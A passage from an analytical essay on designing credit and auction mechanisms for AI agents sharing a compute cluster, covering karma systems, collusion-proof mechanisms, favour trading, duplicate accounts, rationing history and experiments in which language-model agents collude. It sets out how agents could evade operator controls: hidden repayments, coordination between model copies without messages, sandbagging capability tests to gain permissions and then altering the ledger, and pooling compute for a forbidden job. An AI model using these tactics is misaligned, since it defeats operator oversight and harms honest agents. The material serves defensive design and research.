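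Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better under karma than people at the same rank did under random allocation. For example, a typical person in the third-lowest tenth under karma scored 2.4% below the average for random allocation, while the same tenth under random allocation scored 13% below it. The bottom tenth did clearly worse under karma, scoring 52% below that average, compared with 32% below for the bottom tenth under random allocation. Many of them were among the 23 people who dropped out and whose bids the computer set to zero. The researchers replaced the fairness measure they had registered in advance because it would have rated equally bad outcomes as fair. Their reason is sound, but the change makes the fairness result somewhat less convincing than the gain in points.

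Skill made a big difference to how much participants gained. In the version with frequent urgency and free bidding, 28 graduate students from a game theory course had a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants. AI agents that can calculate good bids might do as well as the students, which would make karma more attractive on the cluster than the main experiment suggests. But the experiment didn't test coalitions, and agents that calculate bids well may also be good at exploiting the rules.

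### Issuing credits once, periodically or in a circle

The three ways of supplying credits differ most in how they treat an agent that spends everything early.

| Supply of credits | An agent that runs out early | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Issued once | Can't buy again before the end | Best bids change as the end approaches |
| Reissued every period | Waits for the next payment | Unspent balances build up unless they expire |
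| Recirculated | Recovers as others spend | Idle agents accumulate credits |

Suppose A spends its 30 credits in the first 15 days of the 90-day auction. If the operator issues credits only once, A cannot win any of the remaining 75 days, and B and C can split them with low bids. This is harsh on a new agent that misjudges prices. If the operator instead issues 10 credits a week, A never waits more than seven days for new credits. If the operator divides each winning bid equally among the three agents, and B or C wins each day with a bid of one credit, A regains a third of a credit a day and has enough to bid 2 after six days.

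When budgets refill quickly, agents have less reason to spend carefully. In Ng's simulations, frequent payments led many agents to bid everything they had. Recirculation also rewards idle agents, which is why Mirage taxed savings. People who dropped out of the karma experiment kept collecting their share until they reached the limit of 18 credits, so they would have been among the richest bidders if they had returned.

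Elokda and colleagues prefer recirculation for systems with no planned end, because the total stays constant and agents can keep using the same strategy. Feeding America's food banks also use it, sharing out each day's payments that evening. For the cluster, issuing budgets weekly and letting them decay has much the same effect, limiting both the damage from an early mistake and the reward for staying idle.

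### Why not use money?

Macías, who designed an early karma system for voting, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that a simple money auction is usually better. He writes that money is already a "universal Karma token" and that standard welfare economics suggests people benefit from being able to trade. Anyone who proposes non-tradable credits should therefore explain why trade would be harmful.

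He thinks voting passes this test. A vote's private value to the voter is the chance that it decides the election multiplied by how much the voter cares about the result. In a large electorate that chance is tiny, so even people who care a great deal would sell their votes for almost nothing, and a few rich buyers could decide the result.

Defenders of karma reply that willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. When a ride-hailing company raises its prices at busy times, for instance, the rides go to those who can afford them. If the credits were tradable, people who gave way would get some money, but the rich would still have better access.

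Which side is right about AI agents depends on who owns them. If the agents on a cluster work for different paying customers, Macías has a strong case, because a customer with an urgent job can pay for priority and the others can pay less and wait. If one operator owns all the agents, it has to decide how much money each may spend, so a money auction is just another system of budgets. Even with a single owner, a transfer ban blocks some useful trades. B can't sell its credits to C in a week when B has nothing to run, even if the sale would help both without hurting anyone else. The operator has to weigh those lost trades against the chance that B and C would use transfers to shut out A.

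## What guarantees an honest agent keeps when the others collude

A transfer ban stops one agent from giving credits to another, but the two can still agree on what to bid and report. In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues guarantee every truthful agent a set expected benefit, even if all the others conspire against it. They do not try to prevent such agreements.

With payments, these guaranteed amounts add up to the most that the whole group could achieve. The honest agents keep their guaranteed amounts whatever a coalition does, so the coalition's members can share no more than they could have secured by being honest.

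### How payments protect A

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives a small example that also applies to the cluster. Suppose A, B and C must decide whether to install a software update. For each agent, the update is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, and only that agent knows which. The operator installs it if at least two agents report 10. If all three report honestly, the total value averages 9, or 3 per agent.

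Whenever a report changes what another agent can expect, the affected agent pays the reporting agent the amount of the change. If the change is for the worse, the payment goes the other way. The operator processes the reports one at a time, and the figures here average over all possible orders. If two agents report 10, each pays 1 to the third, which has to put up with the update. If only one reports 10, the update is off and the other two pay that agent 3 each. If all three agree, nobody pays. An honest A then does equally well on average whatever B and C report:

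| Reports from B and C | A's result if the update costs it 6 | A's result if it is worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| One 10, one −6 | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| Both −6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Since the total averages at most 9, B and C can't expect more than 6 between them, which they would get by being honest.

Under AGV, an older payment rule, A's average would be 1, 5 or 1 in the three rows. Each agent still does best by reporting honestly if the others do, but coalitions can profit. If the update is worth −6 to B and 10 to C, they can both report 10. This raises their joint benefit from 1 to 6 when A reports −6, and from 3 to 4 when A reports 10.

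Even a rule that makes honesty the safest choice for every bidder can allow a bad outcome. In a second-price auction, suppose an item is worth 0 or 2 to B and 1 or 3 to C. If C always bids 3 and B always bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid. C then gets the item for nothing, even when it is worth 2 to B and only 1 to C.

### Running totals instead of payments

Agents on the cluster have no money to compensate each other. The version of the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism without payments, NTU-GUM (NTU stands for non-transferable utility), records what the payments would have been and limits how much one agent's reports can harm another.

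Csóka's *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* gives an example in which the operator assigns one slot to one of three agents, A, B and C, in each of *T* rounds. The slot's value is uniformly distributed between 2 and 14 for A and between 5 and 11 for B, and is always 8 for C. The agents first describe how their needs vary, then report a value in every round.

Each agent has a "fair floor", the average value it would get per round if all three agents had needs like its own and the highest value won every round. A's needs range from 2 to 14, and the highest of three draws from that range averages 11. A would win a third of the rounds, so its floor is 3⅔. B's floor is 3⅙ and C's is 2⅔.

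Giving every slot to the highest report would produce the largest total, but A would average 4.94 per round, B 3 and C 2. B and C would be below their floors, and A couldn't compensate them. The mechanism therefore multiplies A's reports by 0.84 and B's by 0.96 before comparing them with C's. Honest agents then average about 3.79 (A), 3.26 (B) and 2.79 (C).

The operator also keeps running totals of how each agent's reports affect each of the others. For example, C expects 2.79 per round before anyone has reported. If A reports more than 9.52, C cannot win the round, and A's total with C falls by 2.79. If A reports less, C's chances improve and the total rises by 1.66. An honest A reports more than 9.52 in 37% of rounds, so these changes average zero. If the total falls to −2.93√*T* ln *T*, the operator excludes A from the remaining rounds.

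Over 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 2,700. An honest A's total would typically differ from zero by only about 215, so bad luck would almost never exclude it. If A reported 14 every time, it would win every round until it hit the limit, after about 970 rounds.

### How long the guarantee takes to become useful

Over *T* rounds, an honest A can secure a total of at least

3⅔*T* − 10.26√*T* ln *T* − 13.25.

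The middle term is needed because there are no payments. B and C can each harm A by up to 5.13√*T* ln *T* without compensating it, so the guarantee subtracts both limits in full. The final 13.25 allows for the small chance that A is excluded through bad luck. The table also shows how long A could report 14 in every round without penalty.

| Total rounds | What an honest A can secure per round | Rounds before constant exaggeration excludes A |
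|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing useful (the formula is negative) | 48 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 970 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 14,500 |

Taking turns would give A 2.67 per round without any reports. The guarantee exceeds that only after about 8,700 rounds, which is nearly 24 years if the operator allocates the cluster one day at a time, or two months with ten-minute slots.

Csóka can prove these figures, but A would usually do better. Csóka calls the loss terms "far from optimal" and conjectures that better techniques could reduce the loss to the order of ln *T*. If so, the guarantee would become useful much sooner.

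### Why resets weaken the guarantee

Csóka's model has no expiry, so what follows about resets and decay is inference. Suppose the operator clears all the running totals every 1,000 rounds. Each block of 1,000 then works like a separate game, and A can secure only 1.4 per round, however long the cluster runs. Over 10,000 rounds, the resets cut A's guarantee by almost half. They also help agents that lie, because one that constantly exaggerates can win 2,300 of those rounds instead of 970.

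Gradual decay causes a similar problem. If the totals shrink by a fraction *d* each round, the debt that A owes C for constant exaggeration cannot exceed 2.79/*d*. With the limits set for 10,000 rounds, decay of 0.11% per round keeps that debt below 2,700, so the operator never excludes A.

Even if the operator tightens the limits, an agent with limit *B* can keep doing up to *dB* of harm per round indefinitely, because decay erases up to that much of its recorded harm each round. Without decay, it could do at most *B* over the whole run. Preventing hoarding requires old savings to decay quickly, but this guarantee requires the record of old harm to decay slowly.

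### Counting wins instead

A simpler rule works much better with resets. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) studies a mechanism with no credits or reported values. Agents only say whether they want the slot, and it goes to the requesting agent with the fewest past wins relative to its fair share.

An agent with a one-third share is "blocked" in a round if it would not get the slot even if it asked. Fikioris and colleagues show that, apart from a small fixed error, the agent wins at least one round for every two in which it is blocked. To keep blocking the agent, the others must win rounds themselves, and those wins move them behind it in the queue.

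A can use this by asking for more than its best third of the slots. If it asks for its best 69%, the others can block it in at most about 58% of rounds, so it wins at least 29% of all rounds, and those slots are worth 9.86 each on average. That secures 2.86 per round, compared with 2.4 from asking only for its best third. The fixed error reduces A's total value by at most about 6.7, so the guarantee is 2.79 per round after 100 rounds. NTU-GUM's guarantee for A is higher only after about 15,000 rounds.

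Each reset repeats the fixed error but adds no other loss, so the operator can restart the count whenever an agent joins or leaves. Fikioris and colleagues point out that credit auctions must restart at times fixed in advance to avoid unnecessary losses. An agent saving credits for next week loses them if the operator wipes its balance today.

Resets also limit hoarding, because an agent can save up priority by keeping its win count low. Suppose A asks for nothing for twelve weeks while B and C win 42 days each. A can then take the cluster for the next 42 days in a row. If the operator clears the counts every four weeks, the longest such run is about nine days, and an honest A can still secure 2.62 per round. This is slightly less than A would get from taking turns, which is the tradeoff for limiting hoarding.

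The guarantee is much weaker when needs persist. If A's jobs come in long runs, the others can tell from its requests when it is in a busy spell and concentrate on blocking it then. Fikioris and colleagues measure independence between rounds on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that today's need is no help in predicting tomorrow's. At 0.2, an agent with a small share cannot secure more than a sixth of its ideal utility. NTU-GUM keeps its long-run guarantee in this case, but the main loss term in Csóka's general bound becomes 25 times larger.

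### What 0.872 and 0.779 measure

Csóka describes the prior-free mechanism as 0.872-approximately utility-maximising. This means that no allocation that holds each agent to its fair share of the rounds could give every agent more than 1.147 (1/0.872) times its fair floor. The figure doesn't measure what fraction of the greatest possible total the agents receive.

If agents may win more or less than their shares, the limit rises to 1.283, which gives the other factor, 0.779. The mechanism is the same in both comparisons, and 0.872 is higher only because the share requirement rules out some competing allocations.

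Both factors cover the worst possible combination of agents. In the three-agent example, no allocation could raise all the floors by more than about 4%. The factors leave out the losses that grow with √*T* ln *T*, so they describe very long runs.

Fikioris and colleagues instead measure an agent's outcome against its own ideal utility. They show that an agent with share α can secure at least 1/(2 − α) of its ideal whatever its needs look like, which is 60% for a one-third share. This guarantee looks worse than Csóka's factors partly because the agents often can't all reach their ideals at once. Csóka converts the general 63% limit on such guarantees into a comparison with other allocations and gets a factor of 0.632, which the new analysis raises to 0.779.

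A's ideal is 4 per round. Its fair floor is 92% of that ideal, and counting wins secures 71% of it. But A needs a very long run to get close to 92%.

### What "collusion-proof" covers

The guarantees give A a fallback, but they don't stop B and C from forming a coalition, and Csóka stresses that they don't predict that agents will be honest. A fallback may not be an agent's best choice even when the others are behaving well, as Lin and colleagues found with competitive subsidies. If all the agents ask only for their best rounds, they don't spend their whole budgets, so each has a reason to ask more often. Raising prices by about 2% removes this incentive but lowers the guarantee from 62.5% to about 61% of the ideal.

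The argument that collusion is unprofitable is also weaker without payments. With payments, the guaranteed amounts add up to the whole achievable total, so there is no surplus for a coalition to capture. In the three-agent example without payments, an honest A expects 3.79 per round but can secure only 2.7 over 10,000 rounds. The theorem doesn't rule out B and C taking some of the difference.

If all three agents collude, there is no honest agent for the guarantee to protect. They could agree to spend the week on a job that the operator would have forbidden. The operator is not a participant, so it has no guaranteed utility, and the best allocation for the agents may be bad for the operator. The mechanism also can't account for favours that B and C exchange outside its records.

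Csóka assumes private values, meaning that an agent's benefit depends only on its own needs and actions and on public decisions. This assumption fails if agent A's job needs a dataset that agent B is preparing, because B can harm A by delivering bad data even if A gets every slot it was promised.

The proofs also assume that agents' needs are independent and that the others don't know A's current need when they report, though they may know its entire past. Independence is doubtful when everyone faces the same deadline, as the researchers using Mirage often did. B and C may well know A's current need on a cluster where they can read its job queue. In the software example, if they knew that the update was worth −6 to A, they could both report 10 and leave A with −4 every time.

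The mechanism can handle agents that leave and come back, even when they do so to help an ally. But the operator needs to know who the participants are. If B enters a duplicate account and the operator treats it as a fourth agent with an equal share, A's fair floor falls from 3.67 to 2.9.

### Agents with unknown abilities

Csóka's agents can take hidden actions, but the designer knows which actions are possible. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops this assumption. Its designer doesn't know what an AI agent wants, what it can do or what information it has.

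The assumption is that an agent can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, but can't fake one by passing a test that is beyond it. The designer therefore has to prevent a double deviation, in which an agent pretends to be weak and then uses the ability it hid. On the cluster, an agent might fail a test of its hacking skills, receive broad permissions as a result, and then alter the ledger.

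Whether tests help depends on how ability and motives are related. Bergemann and colleagues consider a simple case in which the two vary together. If more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, tests let the designer do as well as if it knew everything about each agent. If more capable agents have worse aims, tests are useless, and the designer can do no better than to give every agent the same set of permitted actions.

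Bergemann and colleagues' general results for several agents do not cover collusion. The results show that the desired behaviour is one possible equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. For a special case with two agents whose biases are linked in a known way, they design rewards that produce a single equilibrium, but they leave general mechanisms of this kind, which could deter collusion, to future work. The framework is also static, so it does not separately model saving or repeated dealings between agents.

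One of their examples shows why this gap matters. Restated for the cluster, two agents must decide whether to run a job that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The operator wants them to run it only if it is safe, but both agents would prefer to run it anyway. If the job is safe, both see the signal H. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees L instead. The operator rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's:

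| Reports | Score for each agent |
|---|---|
| Both H | 7/9 |
| One H, one L | 1/9 for reporting H, 1 for reporting L |
| Both L | −1 |

The operator also cancels the agents' private benefit from running the job and prohibits any action that doesn't fit the reports. If each agent expects the other to be honest, honesty is its best choice, and the operator gets the right decision every time.

Suppose the two agents agree to always report H. Each scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 for honest reporting. The job always runs, so the operator gets the right decision only half the time. Multiplying the scores by a larger number doesn't help, because it increases the reward for colluding too.

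This agreement is fragile if the agents meet only once, since either could raise its score from 7/9 to 1 by reporting L. Agents that share a cluster for months can punish a partner that breaks the agreement.

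## Pooling without a transfer

Even under a transfer ban, B can use its budget to help with C's jobs. How well this replaces a transfer depends on what the operator sells, how often the agents meet and whether one agent can earn from another's purchases.

### Clothing coupons in wartime Britain

People have traded rights they were forbidden to transfer. Britain rationed clothes from June 1941, at first giving each adult 66 coupons a year. Selling them was illegal, and the parliamentary record, Hansard (1944), mentions a man sentenced to a month in prison for transferring them. Even so, *Civil Industry and Trade*, a British official war history, reports that the 1941–42 coupon book at one time sold for 2s 6d on the black market, and that a book in 1944 cost about £5, forty times as much.

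Clothing books were worth more to a dishonest buyer than food books, partly because clothing coupons were valid for at least a year and food coupons for only two weeks. Short expiry therefore probably discourages outright sales, since the buyer has little time to use what it buys.

Families also pooled coupons on a large scale. In *Pooling of Clothing Coupons in Families*, a government survey of about 4,600 workers, 70% of the men and 53% of the women did so, according to the table (the text reverses the two figures). About half of those who could answer had received coupons from relatives, and workers had given away no more than one coupon each on average.

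Anyone could hand over a paper coupon, but a computer can refuse every transfer between accounts. The methods that follow don't need one.

### Buying on another's behalf

The simplest method is for B to buy a day on the cluster and run C's job. This works only if B can pass on what it buys. Kash and colleagues point out that this is easy with computing time, because an agent can hand a computation to a partner and get the answer back, whereas relaying a file is more awkward and wasteful.

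The job must also be divisible between buyers. If C needs seven days and the operator sells each day separately, B can pay for three and C for four, as long as C's job can pause and resume under another account. If the operator sells the week as one lot, one account has to pay the full price, so B and C can't combine their credits.

Selling only large lots would hurt agents with small jobs, so a better countermeasure is to limit what each job may use, no matter which agent buys it. Buyers would have to name the job each purchase is for, and the operator would add up the job's use across all accounts. C could then split one job into several that look unrelated. The limit could also block useful cooperation, such as B preparing a dataset that both agents need.

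Checking the buyer's identity doesn't solve the problem, because it shows who is buying a coat but not who will wear it. In August 1941 the Wartime Social Survey's *Investigation into Retailers' Difficulties* asked 988 shops about customers who brought loose coupons instead of a book. Nearly a fifth said that more than 20% of their customers did this, and some shops gave pooling as a reason. In 1947 a member of parliament proposed requiring buyers to show their clothing book and identity card in person, but the government refused because of the burden on shopkeepers and the public (Hansard, 1947).

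### Trading favours

B may help C because it expects help in return. The economist Möbius modelled this in 2001. Two players get random chances to do each other favours, and the recipient gains more from each favour than the giver loses. Only the giver knows when it has a chance to help.

*Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) studies a version in which the players keep count with imaginary chips. Each player starts with *n* chips and gives one up when it receives a favour. A player with no chips receives no more favours until it has done one. The chips exist only in the players' memories, so an operator's ledger would not show them.

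Memory can replace currency much more generally. *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* shows that in three standard models of why people use money, people can reach the same allocation without it if everyone knows the complete record of past transactions. Agents under a transfer ban have no currency but can still remember past dealings, and published auction results supply part of the record.

Suppose that in each week there is a 25% chance that B can help C, a 25% chance that C can help B, and otherwise neither can help. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient. In the long run, every way of dividing the 2*n* chips between the players is equally likely. A favour is missed only when a player that already holds all the chips has the chance to help, so the share missed is

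1/(2*n* + 1).

The more chips there are, the fewer favours are missed, but the more patient the players must be. A player that holds nearly all the chips may not need another for a long time, so it is tempted to keep its resources for itself. The table gives the solutions to Olszewski and Safronov's equations for this example. The last column shows how much the players must value a benefit one week away, relative to the same benefit today, for neither to gain by refusing a favour.

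| Chips each player starts with | Favours missed | Least value of a benefit one week away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 93% |
| 2 | 20% | 98% |
| 5 | 9% | 99.6% |

Olszewski and Safronov prove that almost no favours are missed if the players are patient enough. They prove a similar result for two bidders in a repeated auction who can send each other messages and learn who won, but not what the other bid. The bidder that needs the item more can then win it with a very low bid because the other stands aside. Keeping bids secret is therefore not enough to stop B and C from sharing out the cluster's days.

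These results depend on strong assumptions. There are only two players, in symmetrical positions, and each player's private information takes one of two values, such as urgent or routine need. If the information can take more values, simple chips may capture only part of the possible gain. In larger groups, somebody also has to decide who owes what to whom, for example when two agents do a favour that benefits three others.

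Agents can also repay favours with something the operator doesn't sell. *MAD Chairs* (2025), a paper on games over scarce goods, gives the example of people sharing out plates and cups, where letting someone have a nice cup can count as repayment for a plate. Combining the debts means players don't have to keep separate accounts, which computational limits have made difficult in the past. AI agents could probably keep many such accounts, or repay computing time with data or a favourable review. An operator that monitors only the cluster would then see B's favour but not C's repayment.

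### Why old favours lose value

*Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) shows that two players can do considerably better than they would with chips that are always worth one favour. They do so by letting the exchange rate depend on how much each is owed and letting debts grow or shrink with time. In the best arrangements, the player that is behind becomes better off during periods when neither does the other a favour. Hauser and Hopenhayn call this forgiveness.

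Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, explain why a similar rule helps in their model. Suppose C owes B a favour. B could pretend to have nothing to spare and wait for repayment, and C couldn't tell that B was lying. If the debt shrinks in every period when neither does a favour, B loses something by pretending, so it has a reason to help when it can. Partners get less in total from a simpler arrangement in which debts keep their full value and nobody does a second favour until the first is repaid.

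The operator's credits and the agents' favours can therefore both lose value over time. This limits what an agent can save in credits, but it helps allies cooperate when they trade favours.

Favours also let agents save, because a favour need not decay as credits do. If credits decay by 10% a week, 10 credits saved for ten weeks shrink to 3.5. If B instead spends its 10 credits on C's job today, C can return the favour ten weeks later out of fresh income. B then gets back more than 3.5 credits' worth, unless the agents let the favour shrink as quickly as the credits.

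An operator can make favour trading harder by moving agents between clusters, so that partners seldom meet again. It can also hide balances and job queues, so that C can't tell whether B refused to help or had nothing to spare. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell find that when players rely on punishing each other equally, cooperation collapses completely if there are many periods when nobody can help and favours often fail. If either problem is rare enough, the players can get almost the full benefit of cooperation. However, hiding this information also prevents honest agents from checking that the auction was fair.

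### Sham services and contests

Agents can move credits through fake sales and staged contests wherever the rules pay one agent for another's use. Suppose B and C have 9 credits each in a karma mechanism that gives the winner's bid to the loser. B bids all 9 for something it doesn't need, C bids nothing, and C ends up with 18. If the operator divides the payment equally among 20 agents instead, C receives less than half a credit. With three agents, C still receives 3, although the third agent, A, also gets 3.

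In a scrip system that pays bonuses for completed jobs, B can similarly ask C to do pointless work so that C collects the bonus.

The British government anticipated this problem with clothing coupons. If private sellers of second-hand clothes could take coupons, people could disguise a sale of coupons as the sale of an old coat. Hansard (1942) records that only traders could accept coupons, because otherwise the black market would have had "even greater opportunities". Traders cheated too, by exchanging envelopes of forged coupons or torn-up newspaper for official vouchers. From June 1942, they had to make most transfers of more than 75 coupons through bank accounts, using cheques that nobody else could cash.

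The cluster's operator has a simpler remedy. If every payment goes back to the issuer and no agent earns credits from another's spending, agents gain nothing from a sham transaction. A scrip system can't use this remedy because its participants need to pay each other, so it has to check that the services were real.

### Duplicate accounts

An agent can also pool budgets with itself by opening duplicate accounts. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) studies duplicates in a scrip system that gives newcomers no free credits. Duplicates still help their owner there, because each one is another chance to be picked for paid work.

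Let *r* be an agent's chance of earning a credit in a round, if it volunteers, divided by its chance of needing to spend one. An agent that stops working when it holds *k* credits can pay for a share of its requests equal to

(*r* − *r*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *r*<sup>*k*+1</sup>),

or *k*/(*k* + 1) when *r* is 1. Take an agent with *k* = 10 that has half as many chances to earn as to spend. It can pay for 50% of its requests. One duplicate roughly doubles its chances of earning and raises the figure to 91%. A second raises it to 99.4%, and a third adds only about half a percentage point. Even a modest cost per account should therefore deter most agents from opening many.

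But duplicates become more attractive as they spread, because agents without them are picked less often and have more to gain from opening their own. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to discourage duplicates early.

A few duplicates can sometimes improve the average outcome. Their owners earn credits quickly, stop working sooner and nearly always have something to spend, which leaves more paid work for the other agents. In one example where a fifth of the agents have duplicates, average welfare rises if each of them opens at least two, but the agents without duplicates are worse off unless each owner opens at least eight.

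The same process can crash the system, as in the earlier example, where one duplicate for every fifth agent was enough. The operator can make things worse by mistaking duplicates for newcomers and issuing credits for them. Kash and colleagues recommend against relying on duplicates, since a designer can usually get the same benefit by adjusting the supply of credits or how the system picks volunteers.

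On the cluster, every account receives an income, so duplicates are much more valuable. With one duplicate, B receives 20 of the 40 credits issued each week, and A's share falls from a third to a quarter. With three duplicates, B receives 40 of 60, and A's share falls to a sixth. Each account also has its own cap on savings and, if the operator taxes only large balances, its own tax-free baseline. A duplicate would earn back a one-off fee of 10 credits in a week.

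Lost ration books posed a similar problem, because anyone who falsely reported a loss received a second budget. In the first year of clothes rationing, officials replaced books without much scrutiny, and 800,000 people received 27 million extra coupons. The government then required a signed declaration and a one-shilling stamp. People who had lost their books through carelessness also had to list the clothes they owned, and received only enough coupons to reach a basic standard. In the second period, about half a million people received 14.5 million coupons. Some of the drop in coupons came from smaller replacements, so the totals don't show how many false claims the fee deterred.

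The best countermeasure is to set one budget for each owner and divide it among that owner's accounts, so that opening another account brings no extra income. The operator then needs reliable identity checks.

### Why pooling can help outsiders

Pooling is mostly beneficial in the fixed-price scrip systems that Kash and colleagues study, because a group that shares its credits can keep buying until all its members have run out. In the earlier example, where 46% of agents have no credits, two agents with independent balances are both out of credits only 21% of the time.

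The group also needs a smaller reserve of credits than its members would need separately, because they are unlikely to all need service at once. Its members therefore work less often, which leaves more paid work for everyone else. As the group grows, its members do more jobs for each other without using credits, so outsiders have fewer customers. Outsiders are usually still better off than they would be without the group, because there is less competition for the remaining work. A very large group needs almost no reserve, which also helps outsiders. The main danger is a crash if the supply of credits is already high.

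This result assumes that agents can volunteer only for work they can do themselves. If they can pass jobs to partners, as they easily can with computation, they act as duplicates of each other, with all the same effects.

It also doesn't show that pooling is safe on the cluster. In the scrip model, volunteers provide a service whenever somebody pays for it, so a group can't take service away from outsiders by buying more. The cluster has only seven days to sell each week, so A can't have any day that B and C win. Prices in the scrip model are also fixed, so a group can't outbid anyone. Kash and colleagues acknowledge that if prices could move and there were few suppliers, colluders could form a cartel and set the price of whatever they controlled.

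An operator may worry less about average service than about what a group could do with a lot of computing power. Suppose pooling lets B and C run a training job that the operator considers too dangerous for any agent to control. That result would be unacceptable even if A had been served better every week until then. Kash and colleagues measure how well the agents' requests are met, so their model leaves out this kind of harm.

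### How decay makes pooling more valuable

None of these models combines decaying credits with a transfer ban, so I derive the following from the cap on savings, *y*/*d*. With an income of *y* per period and a decay rate *d* of 5%, one agent can never hold more than 20*y*, so it can't afford a job that costs 50*y*. Three agents can hold up to 60*y* between them, so they can afford the job if each buys a third of it.

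For this to work, the operator must sell the job's computing time in separate parts that the agents can combine. The example also assumes that the agents need all the parts at the same time and can't reserve any in advance, because otherwise one agent could buy them gradually. The table shows how long agents must save if they buy nothing else.

| Decay per period | Periods needed by one agent | Periods needed by three agents | Smallest group that can afford the job |
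|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 17 | 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 19 | 1 |
| 2% | Never | 21 | 2 |
| 5% | Never | 35 | 3 |
| 10% | Never | Never | 6 |

Without decay, pooling saves time, but at 5% decay it allows a purchase that an agent could never save enough for alone. Faster decay therefore raises the reward for pooling, both for hoarders and for honest agents with large jobs. It also means more agents must cooperate, which makes the agreement harder to maintain if they have to keep track of favours.

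Decay of 13% a week kept A's savings just below the 77 credits it needed to take over the cluster, but it doesn't stop B and C from taking it over together. If both save, B can buy four days for 44 credits and C can buy three for 33. B reaches 44 credits in the seventh week, and the two can then shut A out if A has only that week's 10 credits to spend. To prevent this, the operator would have to raise the decay rate to about 23%, which would keep every agent's savings just below 44 credits.

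A direct limit on how much computing time any job or known group can use would do less harm to ordinary saving. Decay could then be used only to keep old balances from building up.

### Copies that need no agreement

Kash and colleagues assume that colluders try to maximise their combined benefit. They admit in a footnote that this may not suit every member, so keeping a group together is a problem. Partly for this reason, they expect most groups to be small.

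Copies of the same AI model may not have this problem. If B and C have the same goal, B gains from C's success and doesn't need repayment. They don't have to count favours, meet repeatedly or be patient. They would help whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, including the third of favours that players with one chip each would miss.

Copies may also be able to coordinate without exchanging anything. Suppose B and C can both see that C's deadline is tomorrow and B's is next week. Each can work out that C should bid and B should not, and each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion because it runs on the same model. The operator then has no message to intercept and no debt to discover, and B's decision not to bid looks like an ordinary choice.

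Agents that use the same model don't necessarily share a goal, though. Two copies working for rival customers may have opposing instructions. Copies with the same goal may also make different choices because they have seen different information or because their outputs are partly random. Experiments are needed to measure how often language models coordinate in practice.

An operator can make prediction harder by running different models on the same cluster, but it should also set one budget per goal instead of one per copy. Ten copies that share a goal and get 10 credits a week each have the same combined income as one agent that gets 100. If the operator applies the savings cap to each copy separately, the group can save ten times the intended amount.

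## What experiments with AI agents show about collusion

Agents built on language models collude in experiments, sometimes when nobody suggests it. They usually collude by agreeing who will take what, and only occasionally by transferring anything. In most of these experiments the agents had no budgets, so the results are better evidence that collusion is a real problem than that decaying budgets or a ban on transfers would prevent it.

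### Agents with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents whose job is to cooperate. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divide up a list of tickets, and each takes at most one. The penalty for taking a ticket is smaller if it suits the agent's skills, and the team loses points when two agents claim the same one. In the other tasks, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies, and office assistants arrange meetings.

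Each task has a score for the whole team, so the researchers can calculate how far the agents fell short of the best possible result. This shortfall is called regret. They also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much that agent could have gained by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of its members. If two allies could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, and the outsiders could each have gained 4, the advantage is 3.

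The main test compares a team that talks on one public channel with the same team when two randomly chosen members also share a private one. The researchers either described the private channel neutrally (the unprompted version) or told the pair to maximise its joint reward (the prompted version). They tested 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and had another language model score the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

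| Effect of adding the private channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The figure of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show a gain by luck. There would be about a one-in-three chance of 11 or more showing a gain, but only a 1% chance of 15 or more. Nakamura and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the unprompted runs. The average advantage rose by 0.31, which is well within the noise, while the collusion score rose reliably, by 0.51. They describe agents that plan in their messages to collude but often don't follow through.

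GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. When the researchers extended its test from 10 random set-ups to 50, the unprompted pair gained a statistically significant advantage. But they had picked this model for the larger test because its first result was high. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones. This is mildly encouraging, although newer models have since overtaken all those the paper names.

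In the ticket task, the scarce resource is tickets that are easy for an agent to complete. The agents have no budgets and pass nothing to each other, so a transfer ban would not have affected the pair. On the computing cluster, the equivalent would be B and C agreeing on which days each will bid for.

The hospital task is closer to a system of budgets, because supplies are scarce and agents can move them. Each hospital loses 10 points for every unit of stock left at the end, which works a little like expiry, and earns 15 for every unit it sends to another hospital. As written, this formula would reward two hospitals for sending the same supplies back and forth. The researchers did not vary the penalty or the reward. A transfer ban would stop a coalition from directing supplies to its own members, but it would also stop the sharing that the task requires.

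Coalitions instructed to collude did better in the hospital task when they included the agent that controlled the central stockpile. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they had too few useful actions. An operator should therefore worry about which agents control a shared resource as well as which have large balances.

In prompted runs of the ticket task, a monitor read the agents' private messages and reported any coalition's plans to the whole team. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 across 40 matched runs.

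### Accepting a secret advantage

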